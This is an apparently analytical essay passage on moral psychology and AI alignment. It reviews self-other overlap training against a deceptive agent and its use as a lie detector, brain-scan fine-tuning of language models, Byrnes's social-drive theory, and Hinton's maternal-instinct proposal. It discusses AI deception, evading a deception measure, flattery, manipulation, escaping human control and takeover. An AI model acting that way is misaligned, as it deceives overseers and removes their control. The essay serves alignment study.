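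The researchers then trained the deceptive agent with the overlap loss for another 10,000 episodes. It came to behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. This seems impressive at first, since the training still rewarded deception.

However, the "self" activations came from moments when the red agent was out of sight, and the "other" activations came from the same moments with the red agent artificially added to the view. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to act as if nobody is following it, and an agent on its own has no reason to visit the fake goal. The blue agent may have stopped deceiving the red agent because it had largely stopped responding to the red agent at all. The same training could make it worse at noticing when the red agent is trapped and needs help.

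This also affects a proposed use of overlap as a lie detector. Average overlap distinguished the original honest agents from the deceptive ones with 94% accuracy when the researchers used 100 to 500 episodes, and perfectly when they used more. Carauleanu and colleagues hope that such a measure would be hard to fake. But an agent that watched the red agent to rescue it would also respond differently when the red agent was in view, so it might have low overlap too.

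### Distinctions a moral agent needs

Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether their language models could still distinguish themselves from Bob after training. In the "Perspectives" scenario, the model finds an object in one room of a game show set, and Bob finds a similar one in another room. The host asks where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys answered correctly 95.2% of the time.

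So the training didn't erase the difference between self and other. But the question is easy, because the story mentions the room where Bob saw the object and the model only has to repeat it. A harder test would give Bob a false belief, or a need that conflicts with what the model would choose for itself. A hungry nurse, for example, has to remember that a patient must not eat before surgery.

People manage this because they can see a similarity between two situations without valuing them equally. *Against empathy-by-default* makes this point in response to the writer Beren Millidge, who suggested in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn what is rewarding. Tofu and feta are similar in some ways, but people can easily like one and dislike the other. Similar representations of oneself and a friend therefore need not produce concern for the friend. A language model could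 likewise have similar activations for itself and Bob at one layer and still separate them at a later one, or learn to separate them again in further training. Lulla and colleagues easily made models callous, so it would be unwise to assume that the effects of overlap training are permanent.

Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing the method on models trained to hide their intentions for long periods. They also suggest using the assistant and user labels as self and other, which could affect the model's behaviour in every conversation. Preserving useful distinctions between the two would then be more important, since an assistant has to keep track of what the user knows and wants.

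To protect the model's existing abilities, they would add a second term to the loss, as they did for the blue agent. The difficulty is that honest and dishonest behaviour often need the same abilities. A model has to work out what Bob believes both to deceive him and to correct his mistake.

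## Brain scans of judgements about intention, and language models trained on them

Judging what Bob has done also involves working out what he believes. Most people judge a failed poisoner more harshly than someone who accidentally kills a colleague with poison from a jar labelled "sugar". A machine that considered only results would judge the accidental killer more harshly.

Judgements about intention depend on mentalising, so neuroscientists have looked for signs of them in the right temporoparietal junction. In 2024 a small team used scans from this research to train language models. They believed they were the first to try this with moral judgement.

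### How much intention counts

Experimenters separate intention from outcome by writing four versions of each story. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016) describes a shop worker called Steve who puts a box on a shelf above his workmate Nathan. Steve thinks either that the shelf will hold or that it will break, and then it either holds or breaks. The four versions are a harmless act, an accident, a failed attempt and an intentional harm.

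In *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms*, 49 people rated stories of these four kinds. Intention explained about 82% of the variation in ratings that the other effects left unexplained, and outcome about 72%. (These add up to more than 100% because each is a share of a different total.) The outcome also mattered more when the person had meant no harm. A weighted average of intention and outcome can't reproduce this, because it gives the outcome the same weight whatever the intention. But part of the effect may come from the rating scale, since a failed murder already gets a harsh rating, which leaves less room to rate a successful one more harshly.

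### Disrupting the region

In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested whether people need this region to take intentions into account. In one experiment, volunteers received magnetic pulses for 25 minutes and then rated actions from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). In another, the pulses came in half-second bursts at the moment of judgement. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, but she gets across unharmed. In both experiments, stimulating the region made verdicts significantly more lenient than stimulating a nearby control site did, but only for failed attempts at harm such as this one.

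One experiment had only 8 people and the other had 12, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, says in MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* that the pulses bias people's judgements without completely reversing them.

Later experiments used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses, and their results don't agree. Leloup and colleagues describe one study in which stimulation changed verdicts on failed attempts and another in which it changed only verdicts on accidents. In their own first experiment, with 48 students, a current meant to suppress the region made people slightly harsher about accidents, though the result was only marginally significant. In their second, a stronger current of the same type made people clearly more lenient. Participants also answered different questions in the two experiments,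 one about blame and the other about punishment.

These studies make it likely that the region affects how people use intentions, but they don't show how. Leloup and colleagues suggest that it may have several roles, including processing excuses. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) still describes the brain dynamics behind judgements of intention as debated.

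### Reading intention from a pattern of activity

Disrupting a brain region doesn't reveal what information it holds. Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, looked for that information in brain scans of people reading about harm. In one story, "you" harm a cousin who has a peanut allergy, and you either knew about the allergy or didn't.

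The scanner divided the brain into small blocks called voxels, each 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres. The researchers located the right temporoparietal junction in each person and measured how strongly each voxel in it responded. They then split each person's scans in half and compared the patterns of voxel responses between the halves. If the region's activity reflects intention, the patterns for intentional harm should resemble each other more than they resemble those for accidental harm.

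The table gives the average correlations between patterns, converted from the transformed scale that the researchers used.

| Experiment | People | Stories of each kind | Patterns for the same kind of harm | Patterns for different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| All three | 53 | – | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The difference was small, but it appeared in all three experiments, and none of the other mentalising regions showed it. In the third experiment people only answered true-or-false questions about the stories, so the region seems to register intention even when nobody asks for a moral judgement. The experiments also used different words to convey intention, so the region probably wasn't just responding to particular phrases.

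This signal is weak in any one person. The pooled difference is about 0.54 of its standard deviation across people. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 70% of people would show a difference in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Each pattern is also an average over several stories, so a scan of one person reading one story would give a designer very little evidence about whether the harm was intentional.

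People whose brain activity patterns differed more between accidental and intentional harm also differed more in how they judged the two (r = 0.6, 29 people). The 95% confidence interval is wide because the sample is small, running from about 0.30 to 0.79, but the correlation was similar in both experiments that asked for verdicts.

Two further results make it doubtful that this pattern is the brain's general record of intention. The pattern did not differ detectably between failed attempts and harmless acts, although failed attempts are the cases in which magnetic pulses changed people's verdicts. And in a fourth experiment, 16 autistic adults showed no detectable difference between the patterns for intentional and accidental harm, yet still judged intentional harm much more harshly. They did blame people somewhat more for accidents than the comparison group did. So people can apparently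 make most of the distinction without this pattern, or at least without a version a scanner can detect. Koster-Hale and colleagues regard activity in the region as only one input to moral judgement.

### Turning scans into something a model can learn

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used a public set of scans from this line of research. The volunteers read each story in four parts (background, action, outcome and intent) and rated its wrongness from 1 to 4, as Brown, Dungan and colleagues describe in *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations*.

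A single scan contains tens of thousands of voxels. Karpov and colleagues used a version of the data that reduces each scan to 1,024 numbers, each summarising the activity of the voxels in one region of a standard brain atlas. The regions overlap slightly at their edges.

Blood oxygen rises several seconds after the neurons respond, so the team then had to choose which moment of the scan to use. They tried averaging all the time points, or using the middle one, one for each part of the story, or one near the end. Using one near the end tended to work best.

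The language models were BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which classify text instead of writing it. Each model processes a story together with a special marker, whose activations serve as a summary of the text. The researchers attached a small extra layer, called a head, that used this summary to predict activity in each of 1,024 brain regions. Fine-tuning then adjusted the model to bring its predictions closer to the recorded activity. A second head learned to give moral verdicts on everyday situations from ETHICS, a benchmark that pairs short descriptions of behaviour with people's judgements. The researchers hoped that learning to predict the scans would change the model's internal representations in ways that also improved its verdicts.

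### What a brain score measures

To measure how closely a model's representations match brain activity, researchers first record the model's activations as it reads a set of stories. They fit a regression that predicts brain activity from those activations, and then use the regression to predict activity for stories they had set aside:

brain score = correlation between predicted and measured activity on new stories

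Karpov and colleagues calculated this for each layer of the model and averaged the results. A model can get a positive score without training on scans, because the regression can use what the model has already learned from text. Incidental features of the text can also raise the score, so a positive score doesn't show that the model and the brain work in the same way.

### The null result

The team's 450 training runs took 292 hours. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the ordinary ETHICS test of everyday moral judgement, on which guessing would get about half right.

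| Model (parameters) | Average, verdicts only | Average, verdicts and scans | Best run, verdicts only | Best run, verdicts and scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (108 million) | 58.3 (7 runs) | 57.0 (35 runs) | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| BERT-large (333 million) | 59.2 (16 runs) | 62.0 (28 runs) | 79.3 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-large (355 million) | 79.0 (18 runs) | 80.6 (4 runs) | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge (864 million) | 64.1 (3 runs) | 52.9 (9 runs) | 92.3 | 70.0 |

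Adding the scans did not consistently improve performance. BERT-large did a little better with them, but it also had more runs, and so more chances of a good result by luck. DeBERTa did much worse, though three runs are too few for a useful comparison. Many runs ended up close to 50%, so the averages depend heavily on how many times the model failed to learn anything.

This spread means the experiment can rule out a dramatic improvement from these scans, but could not have detected a gain of two or three points. In one breakdown of the results, seven RoBERTa runs had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If two groups of seven runs each vary that much, their averages have to differ by more than 20 points for us to be fairly confident that the difference is real.

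The brain scores barely changed either. DeBERTa had the highest score before fine-tuning, 0.271, and training on both verdicts and scans raised it to 0.273. The same training lowered BERT-large from 0.217 to 0.213 and RoBERTa from 0.173 to 0.156. All these changes are small compared with the standard deviations, which were around 0.1.

Karpov and colleagues also compared regions linked to morality, mentalising and language with visual regions, where they expected no improvement. The models did no better in the other regions than in the visual ones. The volunteers read from a screen, so their visual regions would have responded to the text too, and part of the score in every region may reflect simple features such as the amount of text.

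RoBERTa had the lowest brain score of the three models scored but gave much better verdicts than BERT-large on average. Training on verdicts alone also lowered RoBERTa's brain score, to 0.145. With three models, this evidence is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that a model with a higher brain score will be a better moral judge.

### Were the models too small?

One possible explanation is that these models were too old and too weak. Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, compared 14 newer models with BERT, using scans of people listening to 99 minutes of *The Little Prince*. The newer models predicted activity in language regions better than BERT did, and those that scored higher on a language test tended to predict brain activity better. Most models predicted brain activity best from their middle layers, so averaging over all the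 layers, as Karpov and colleagues did, may understate how well a model matches the brain.

Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026), in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, used models with 8 to 21 billion parameters and scans of seven people in conversation. The models predicted activity well beyond the language regions, and predicted it better when given more of the preceding conversation. A newer model would therefore probably start with a higher brain score on the moral stories too.

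But model size doesn't easily explain why training on scans had so little effect. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) changed how well even small models predicted brain activity. Their largest model had about a billion parameters, and they also used BERT-base, the smallest model in the moral experiment.

Merlin and Toneva trained models to be worse at predicting brain activity. They attached a head that predicted brain scans of people reading stories, then reversed the training signal from the head to the rest of the model. This trained the head to use information that predicted the scans, and the rest of the model to remove that information. A second head kept the model good at predicting words. The control models were trained the same way, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

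On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost brain information did worse overall than the controls. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of scans and was inconsistent with the other, where the training had removed less brain information. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading is that a model uses some of the same information to predict brain activity as it uses to handle grammar and meaning, so removing that information would harm its language even if resembling the brain doesn't matter in itself.

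They also trained models to predict the scans better. These models beat the shuffled controls in every setting, but the original models, which had no brain training, beat them in some. The comparison with the controls isn't quite fair, since the controls still had the reversed signal and the improved models did not. Merlin and Toneva also cite a 2025 study by Omer Moussa and colleagues in which brain training substantially improved how well a speech model handled meaning. So scans can sometimes help a model with language, which makes the whole approach harder to dismiss, but none of this work tested moral judgement.

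### Too few stories and too much noise

Karpov and colleagues blame a shortage of data, and the newer work largely supports them. In the experiment by Koster-Hale and colleagues, which used the same four-part stories, each volunteer read 60 of them in about 33 minutes. At one scan every two seconds, that makes roughly 1,000 scans per person, which is not far below the 1,211 per person in one of the sets that Merlin and Toneva used. Their other set had 4,028. But a model that learns from one moment per story gets only 60 examples from each person. More volunteers would make the average response to each story less noisy, but the model would still receive the same stories.

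The reduction to 1,024 regions may have done even more damage. Koster-Hale and colleagues found the difference between intentional and accidental harm in the fine pattern of activity within one brain region. They used up to about 85 voxels, all within 9 millimetres of the region's most responsive point. If an atlas divides a brain of 1,300 cubic centimetres into 1,024 regions of similar size, only two or three numbers represent the same area. Most of the pattern that carried information about intention could have been lost before training began.

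It is also hard to say whether a brain score of 0.271 is good or bad. Even a perfect model can't predict random noise in a scan, so the best possible score depends on how reliable the scans are:

highest possible score = √(correlation between two scans of the same person reading the same story)

If two such scans correlated at 0.1, the highest possible score would be about 0.32, and DeBERTa would already be close to it. If they correlated at 0.5, the limit would be about 0.71, leaving plenty of room to improve. Karpov and colleagues report no such limit, whereas Merlin and Toneva estimated one for each voxel and trained only on voxels whose limit was above a minimum.

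### What scans could add to the text

Better data might raise the brain scores without improving the verdicts. The signal that Koster-Hale and colleagues found indicates whether a harm was intentional, but the stories already contain that information in plain words. A language model that correctly interprets "you had no idea" gains nothing from faint evidence in a scan that the reader understood it too. The results from Lei and colleagues are consistent with this, since their models became better at predicting brain activity by becoming better at language, with no brain data in their training.

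Scans might be more useful for showing how much weight a person gives to an innocent intention, which the story doesn't reveal. The correlation of 0.6 between people's patterns and their verdicts suggests that the scans contain some of this information. But a model that learns one response to each story for everyone averages out these differences between people. The volunteers also gave ratings, so a designer could learn how lenient each of them was from those alone.

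The shortage of data, which the team's processing made worse, is therefore an increasingly well-supported explanation for why the brain scores didn't rise. It explains less convincingly why the verdicts didn't improve, because nobody has yet shown that moral scans contain anything useful that text and ratings lack, and no experiment has tested this directly.

### A fair test

A better experiment would scan a few people for many hours instead of many people for half an hour. At the pace of the original study, 600 stories would take about five and a half hours per person. That is practical over several sessions, since Nakagi and colleagues recorded roughly two and a half to four hours of conversation with each volunteer. Each story should have all four combinations of intention and outcome, and some stories should appear twice so that the researchers can calculate the highest possible score.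 The researchers should keep the individual voxels and test the model on stories it has not seen in any version.

Researchers could then check whether the model and the brain share information about intention in particular. Nakagi and colleagues erased one kind of information from a model's activations, such as what a speaker is trying to do with a remark, and measured how the predictions of brain activity changed. Researchers could erase the difference between intentional and accidental harm in the same way. If the model's representation of intention matches the brain's, erasing this difference should make predictions worse for the right temporoparietal junction and hardly change them for visual regions.

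To find out whether scans improve a model's moral judgement, the researchers would train the same model on verdicts alone, verdicts with scans, and verdicts with shuffled scans, running each version the same number of times. The test should include new kinds of situation as well as new stories, for example broken promises if the training stories were all about injuries. ETHICS leaves little room for improvement, since the best model trained on verdicts alone already got 92% right.

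The most demanding comparison would be with a model trained on extra verdicts instead of scans. People can judge stories much faster at home than in a scanner, where they have to wait for each part of the story to appear. If the researchers spent the same money on more verdicts and the model did just as well, there would be no practical reason to use the scanner.

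## Reverse-engineering innate human social drives

People who condemn a poisoner during a brain-scanning study already care whether others get poisoned. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to find out where that concern comes from. He thinks it starts in small groups of neurons deep in the brain. These work like a reward function, the formula that determines how much reward a learner gets. If researchers could work out the social part of that formula, designers could put a version of it into a future AI that learns as the brain does.

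The rewards for Zhao's agents and for Yoshida and Man's agents also included concern for others, but those rewards only had to respond to a colour or an energy level. Human compassion responds to things as complicated as a friend's bad news, and Byrnes has spent years working on how an inborn circuit could produce that response.

### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. At birth it has some structure but no knowledge, like an artificial neural network with random weights. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds reflexes and innate drives and sends the signals from which the rest of the brain learns, including the reward prediction error. According to an outside researcher's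 appraisal in the magazine Asterisk, these drives and signals are why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although their learning machinery is much the same.

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) lists Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists as opponents of the idea that the cortex starts without content, because they think evolution equipped the cortex with inborn modules. If they are right, Byrnes is working on a much easier problem than he thinks, because genes could place something like the concept of a friend in the cortex and connect it directly to an instinct.

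Byrnes also has to show that friendship and the sense of justice come from the Steering Subsystem. He points out that MuZero, a game-playing program, would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero. But this shows only that a learner needs some reward. A child whose only innate rewards were food and warmth might still learn to please its parents, who provide both.

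In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes replies that people crave admiration even when it brings them nothing. He would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than to hear the same of an obscure official who could do more for his career. This is a reasonable argument for an innate drive, but it isn't decisive, because a learned taste for admiration could outlast its benefits, just as a rat trained to press a lever for food can keep pressing it when it is no longer hungry.

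### How an innate circuit could respond to a friend's pain

Suppose Anna sees her friend Ben burn his hand on a pan. Everything she knows about Ben, pans and burns is stored in connections her cortex formed during her life. Genes cannot specify in advance which of her neurons will represent Ben, so they cannot wire those neurons to a circuit for compassion. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how the symbols in a mind come to refer to things in the world.

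Byrnes published an answer in 2024 and a third version of it, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in May 2026. The answer does not require an inborn concept of a friend.

Byrnes's account starts with simple sensory circuits in the brainstem, separate from those in the cortex. Some respond to scuttling spiders, others to faces, voices and the way people walk. When Anna sees Ben, these circuits turn her attention towards him and switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

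Other groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn to predict from activity in the cortex what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. After Anna has encountered a few spiders, hearing that one is behind her is enough to make her jumpy. The flag can spread to new situations in the same way, so it also comes on when Ben phones her the next day to tell her about his hand, or when she merely thinks about him.

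One of these predictors deals with pain. Anna's cortex has formed a concept of pain from her own injuries and has linked it with burns, winces and cries. The predictor has learned that she is in pain when this concept is active. It sends its output along a connection that genes can specify, so the Steering Subsystem can use that output even though it has no concept of pans.

The flag then briefly draws Anna's attention away from her own body. Her concept of pain normally has to match the signals from her body, but for a fraction of a second it only has to fit the rest of her thought, which is about Ben and the pan. The concept becomes active and the pain predictor fires. The Steering Subsystem now has the flag and the pain signal at the same time, and an innate circuit can treat the combination as "somebody else is in pain".

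When Anna sees Ben's burn, her own hand is fine, so her brain's prediction of pain is technically a mistake. If her brain learned from such mistakes, she would eventually hardly react to other people's injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that seeing the burn produces a pain signal of 0.3 and that each mistake reduces the signal by 20%. After ten similar accidents, it would be about 0.03. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while Anna is attending to her own body.

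Two further quantities determine how she reacts. One says whether Ben is a friend (positive) or an enemy (negative), and the other is her level of arousal, which reflects how much is at stake for her. A simple way to combine them is:

reward = friendliness × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

If Ben's friendliness is 0.8, Anna's arousal is 0.5 and Ben's apparent pleasure is −0.6, the reward is −0.24, so Anna finds his accident unpleasant and has a reason to fetch cold water. If Ben were a hated rival with a friendliness of −0.8, the reward would be +0.24, and she would enjoy his accident. If he were her boss, with a friendliness of 0.8, her arousal might be 0.9 and the reward −0.43. Byrnes thinks the real circuit is less smooth, with separate, mutually inhibiting groups of neurons for friends and enemies.

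Zhao's agent, by contrast, cannot distinguish another's distress from its own. Anna's brain can, which allows her to help Ben without feeling burned, but also to gloat.

A reader in the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggested a simpler explanation, that people have inborn detectors for facial expressions. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This counts against an explanation based only on faces, but inborn responses to cries or tones of voice would work for blind people too. Another reader asked why Anna's brain wouldn't just learn to stop thinking about Ben's pain. Byrnes accepts that people sometimes do this, as when carers burn out. But he argues that people can't simply choose to believe a friend is happy, because the brain forms beliefs by predicting what it will sense, not by picking whichever belief is more rewarding. So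 his design makes it harder for an agent to deny suffering, but the agent could still avoid thinking about it.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks the same circuit explains why people want approval. The brainstem detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, turns to face you or calls out to you, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. A circuit that is most active at those moments will mainly reward you when other people feel good while thinking about you. *Social drives 2* (2025) calls this Approval Reward. *Social drives 1* (2025), its companion, covers Sympathy Reward, which is concern for how others feel in general.

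| How you see the other person | Their feelings in general | Their feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| As a friend | Sympathy Reward: you like them to be happy | Approval Reward: you like them to think well of you |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you like them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you like to annoy them |

Approval Reward leads people to follow norms. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol will find it rewarding when Doris sees her being honest. The drive has no moral content, however, and would make Carol ruthless if Doris valued ruthlessness. People also choose whose norms to follow. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

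Carol can get some of the reward by imagining Doris's reaction, which Byrnes thinks is what pride is. He guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, though nobody has measured it. This imagined reaction would help explain why people follow norms even when they are sure nobody will find out. Knowing that you won't get caught doesn't immediately stop a theft from feeling shameful, just as knowing that a spider can't escape from a sealed box doesn't stop you feeling uneasy about sitting on it. Byrnes is confident of this only for the short term.

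It is harder to explain why people punish those who break norms. One reader objected that punishing a liar earns approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so Approval Reward could sustain the practice but not start it. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse, like a sister who argues for sushi when they want pizza. In his account, observers then learn that anger at a person usually means dislike of what the person did, so Carol can show Doris that she values honesty by getting angry with a liar. This seems plausible, but Byrnes admits he has not worked out how a disagreement over dinner leads someone to see a sister as an enemy.

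Cecilia Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. Byrnes's theory falls between the two positions, holding that people inherit a desire for approval, which isn't specialised for rules, and learn the norms from those around them.

### What the animal studies establish

The best evidence for the programme comes from mice. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 experiment by Weizhe Hong's group on the medial preoptic area, a region at the front of the hypothalamus known for its role in parenting. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. Neurons in the region became active when a mouse met a stressed adult. When the researchers silenced the neurons that pups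 had activated, the mice comforted adults less. A pathway from the region to the brain's dopamine system controlled both behaviours, and both released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

Other groups have found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help produce loneliness and control mating. Asterisk also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what you would expect if those regions had evolved to hold many specific instructions and the cortex had evolved to learn.

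Neuroscientists have good evidence that the hypothalamus controls some social behaviour, including helping, at least in mice. Byrnes had guessed that the "thinking of a conspecific" flag might be in the medial preoptic area. But the UCLA experiment doesn't test his solution to the symbol grounding problem. A mouse might comfort a stressed companion because of an innate response to a smell or a sound, without using any learned concept. Byrnes similarly suggests that rats might free trapped companions simply because they find a happy squeak rewarding.

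Nobody has found the flag, the friend and enemy neurons, or the momentary loss of attention to one's own body. Byrnes says he is very sure about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure about his specific circuit for compassion and spite, which he calls "oversimplified at best". He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing where its signals go. The Asterisk appraisal is sympathetic but says proper tests will probably need very large brain-mapping projects.

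Personality studies could be an easier test. The theory suggests that people who are not easily aroused should care more about status relative to compassion, because they respond only to strong signals such as eye contact. Byrnes has not checked this and says other factors may matter too. That caution is sensible, but it also means that a negative result would be only weak evidence against the theory.

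### Choosing which drives to copy

Human social drives include spite, envy and a hunger for status, so Byrnes would copy only some of them. A designer could fix the friendliness value above zero, so that the sight of suffering would never be rewarding. Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, since sympathy for their victims and some planning would be enough. Envy could come from a separate rule that makes other people's happiness unpleasant when you are unhappy, and a designer could leave that rule out.

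In this theory, the brain recognises an emotion in others using predictors trained on its own emotions, so an AI that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in people. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to give the AI such emotions at a very low level, or only during training.

Status-seeking is a bigger problem, because Byrnes traces it to the same Approval Reward as norm-following, so a designer can't delete the circuit behind one and keep the other. Byrnes also doesn't want to leave out Approval Reward. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward would make it care about what people want, but he doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

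The AI would also need to direct its concern at the right things. Newly hatched goslings will follow a boot or a box if they see one in the hours when they would normally attach to their mother. An AI with similarly crude detectors might look after teddy bears or ignore some people. Byrnes would use modern image and speech recognition instead, which should help with obvious cases.

### Human drives in a much more capable mind

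People with ordinary social drives mostly behave well among others who can catch and shame them. A far more capable AI might have nothing to fear from anyone. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. Another researcher suggested that human limitations may help keep people decent. Byrnes responded by asking whether the researcher would expect to become malign with more working memory and more time to think. Most people would say no, but extra working memory is a small change compared with the power to deceive everyone on Earth.

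In 2026 Byrnes gave a fuller reply, written partly as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people sometimes act to please someone who can't reward them, such as a fictional character they admire. This kind of pride gives them no reason to manipulate anybody. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

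Byrnes thinks the best chance of making an AI honest is to start from something it enjoys for its own sake. A man who loves wine comes to admire other wine lovers, and then takes pride in being one. An AI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in being honest. The alternative is to make it want the approval of a particular honest person, but then it might learn only to seem honest, which is easier. Byrnes is still unsure how the link between enjoyment and pride works in people, so he hopes this approach would work but doesn't yet have a full design for it.

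The plan also assumes that someone will build an AI that works like the brain, with a reward function and continual learning. Byrnes expects this in roughly 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could come earlier or later. He argues that today's language models differ from such an AI because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and that their fairly good behaviour wouldn't carry over to it. If language models or their successors make a brain-like AI unnecessary, his work will matter much less for AI safety, even if his theory of human social drives is correct.

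### Byrnes's verdict on his own plan

In the same 2026 essay, Byrnes imagined that a team had discovered how to build a brain-like AI and had asked him what reward function to use. He thought the result would probably be human extinction, and that the task was to find plans that were merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

His favourite was an AI with modified human social drives and a strong love of truth, which would study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He wrote of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thought the others were worse. An AI that mainly wanted to be helpful would tend to flatter people. One that acted on its own judgement would probably escape human control, so the outcome would depend entirely on whether its values were right. Even the truth-loving AI might be ignored, or might decide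 to take over because it cared so much about the outcome.

This assessment is bleak, but much of it concerns his imagined scenario, where several teams are close behind and little time is left. He has not shown that the social drives would fail. Nobody has yet built even a small agent with the full circuit, so there is no experiment to compare with those of Zhao's group or Yoshida and Man.

### Maternal instincts

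At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a simpler proposal. He said designers should give AI "maternal instincts", because a baby and its mother are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred to develop cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He had long wanted designers to build fixed objectives and guardrails into AI, and thought these could include empathy and submission to humans.

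The UCLA experiment gives Hinton's idea some biological support because it suggests that care for the young can extend to adults in distress. Byrnes sees little need for a separate drive to love humanity, since he thinks love in the brain relies on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and approval. He also tries to explain how an instinct could respond to a person's needs in situations unlike those in which it evolved, which Hinton's proposal does not explain.

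Li's objection is harder to answer with better engineering. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and when it may leave the house. An AI with a maternal instinct might keep people safe and comfortable while overruling them on everything important. Parents normally give up this control as a child grows up, but adults would never outgrow an AI that remained far more capable than they were. Approval Reward might restrain such an AI by making it want people to approve of how it treated them, unless the AI found it easier to change what they approved of.

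## Whether human moral psychology is fit to copy

Byrnes would leave spite out of a brain-like AI, and Hinton would give AI a mother's concern for her child. Both want to copy only some parts of human nature, which makes sense only if designers can tell the good parts from the bad and separate them. Critics doubt that people are a fit model because their moral judgements are unstable, biases and bodily states distort those judgements, facts about brains don't show what is right, and nobody can infer people's values from their brains or behaviour without further assumptions.

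### Verdicts that change with the wording

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first. Only 22% chose that programme. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the choice of at least half the people. A 2014 project repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half the original size.

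*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If half of people approve of an action under one wording, an effect of 0.22 means that roughly 59% approve under the other. That shift is much smaller than the one in the disease problem, but it would be a scandal if a clerk's phrasing raised a court's conviction rate by the same amount.

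The order of the questions affects people's judgements too. People who judge the footbridge dilemma first often then reject hitting the switch as well, apparently to be consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups on several sets of cases and found order effects of similar size in all three. The order of the cases also changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

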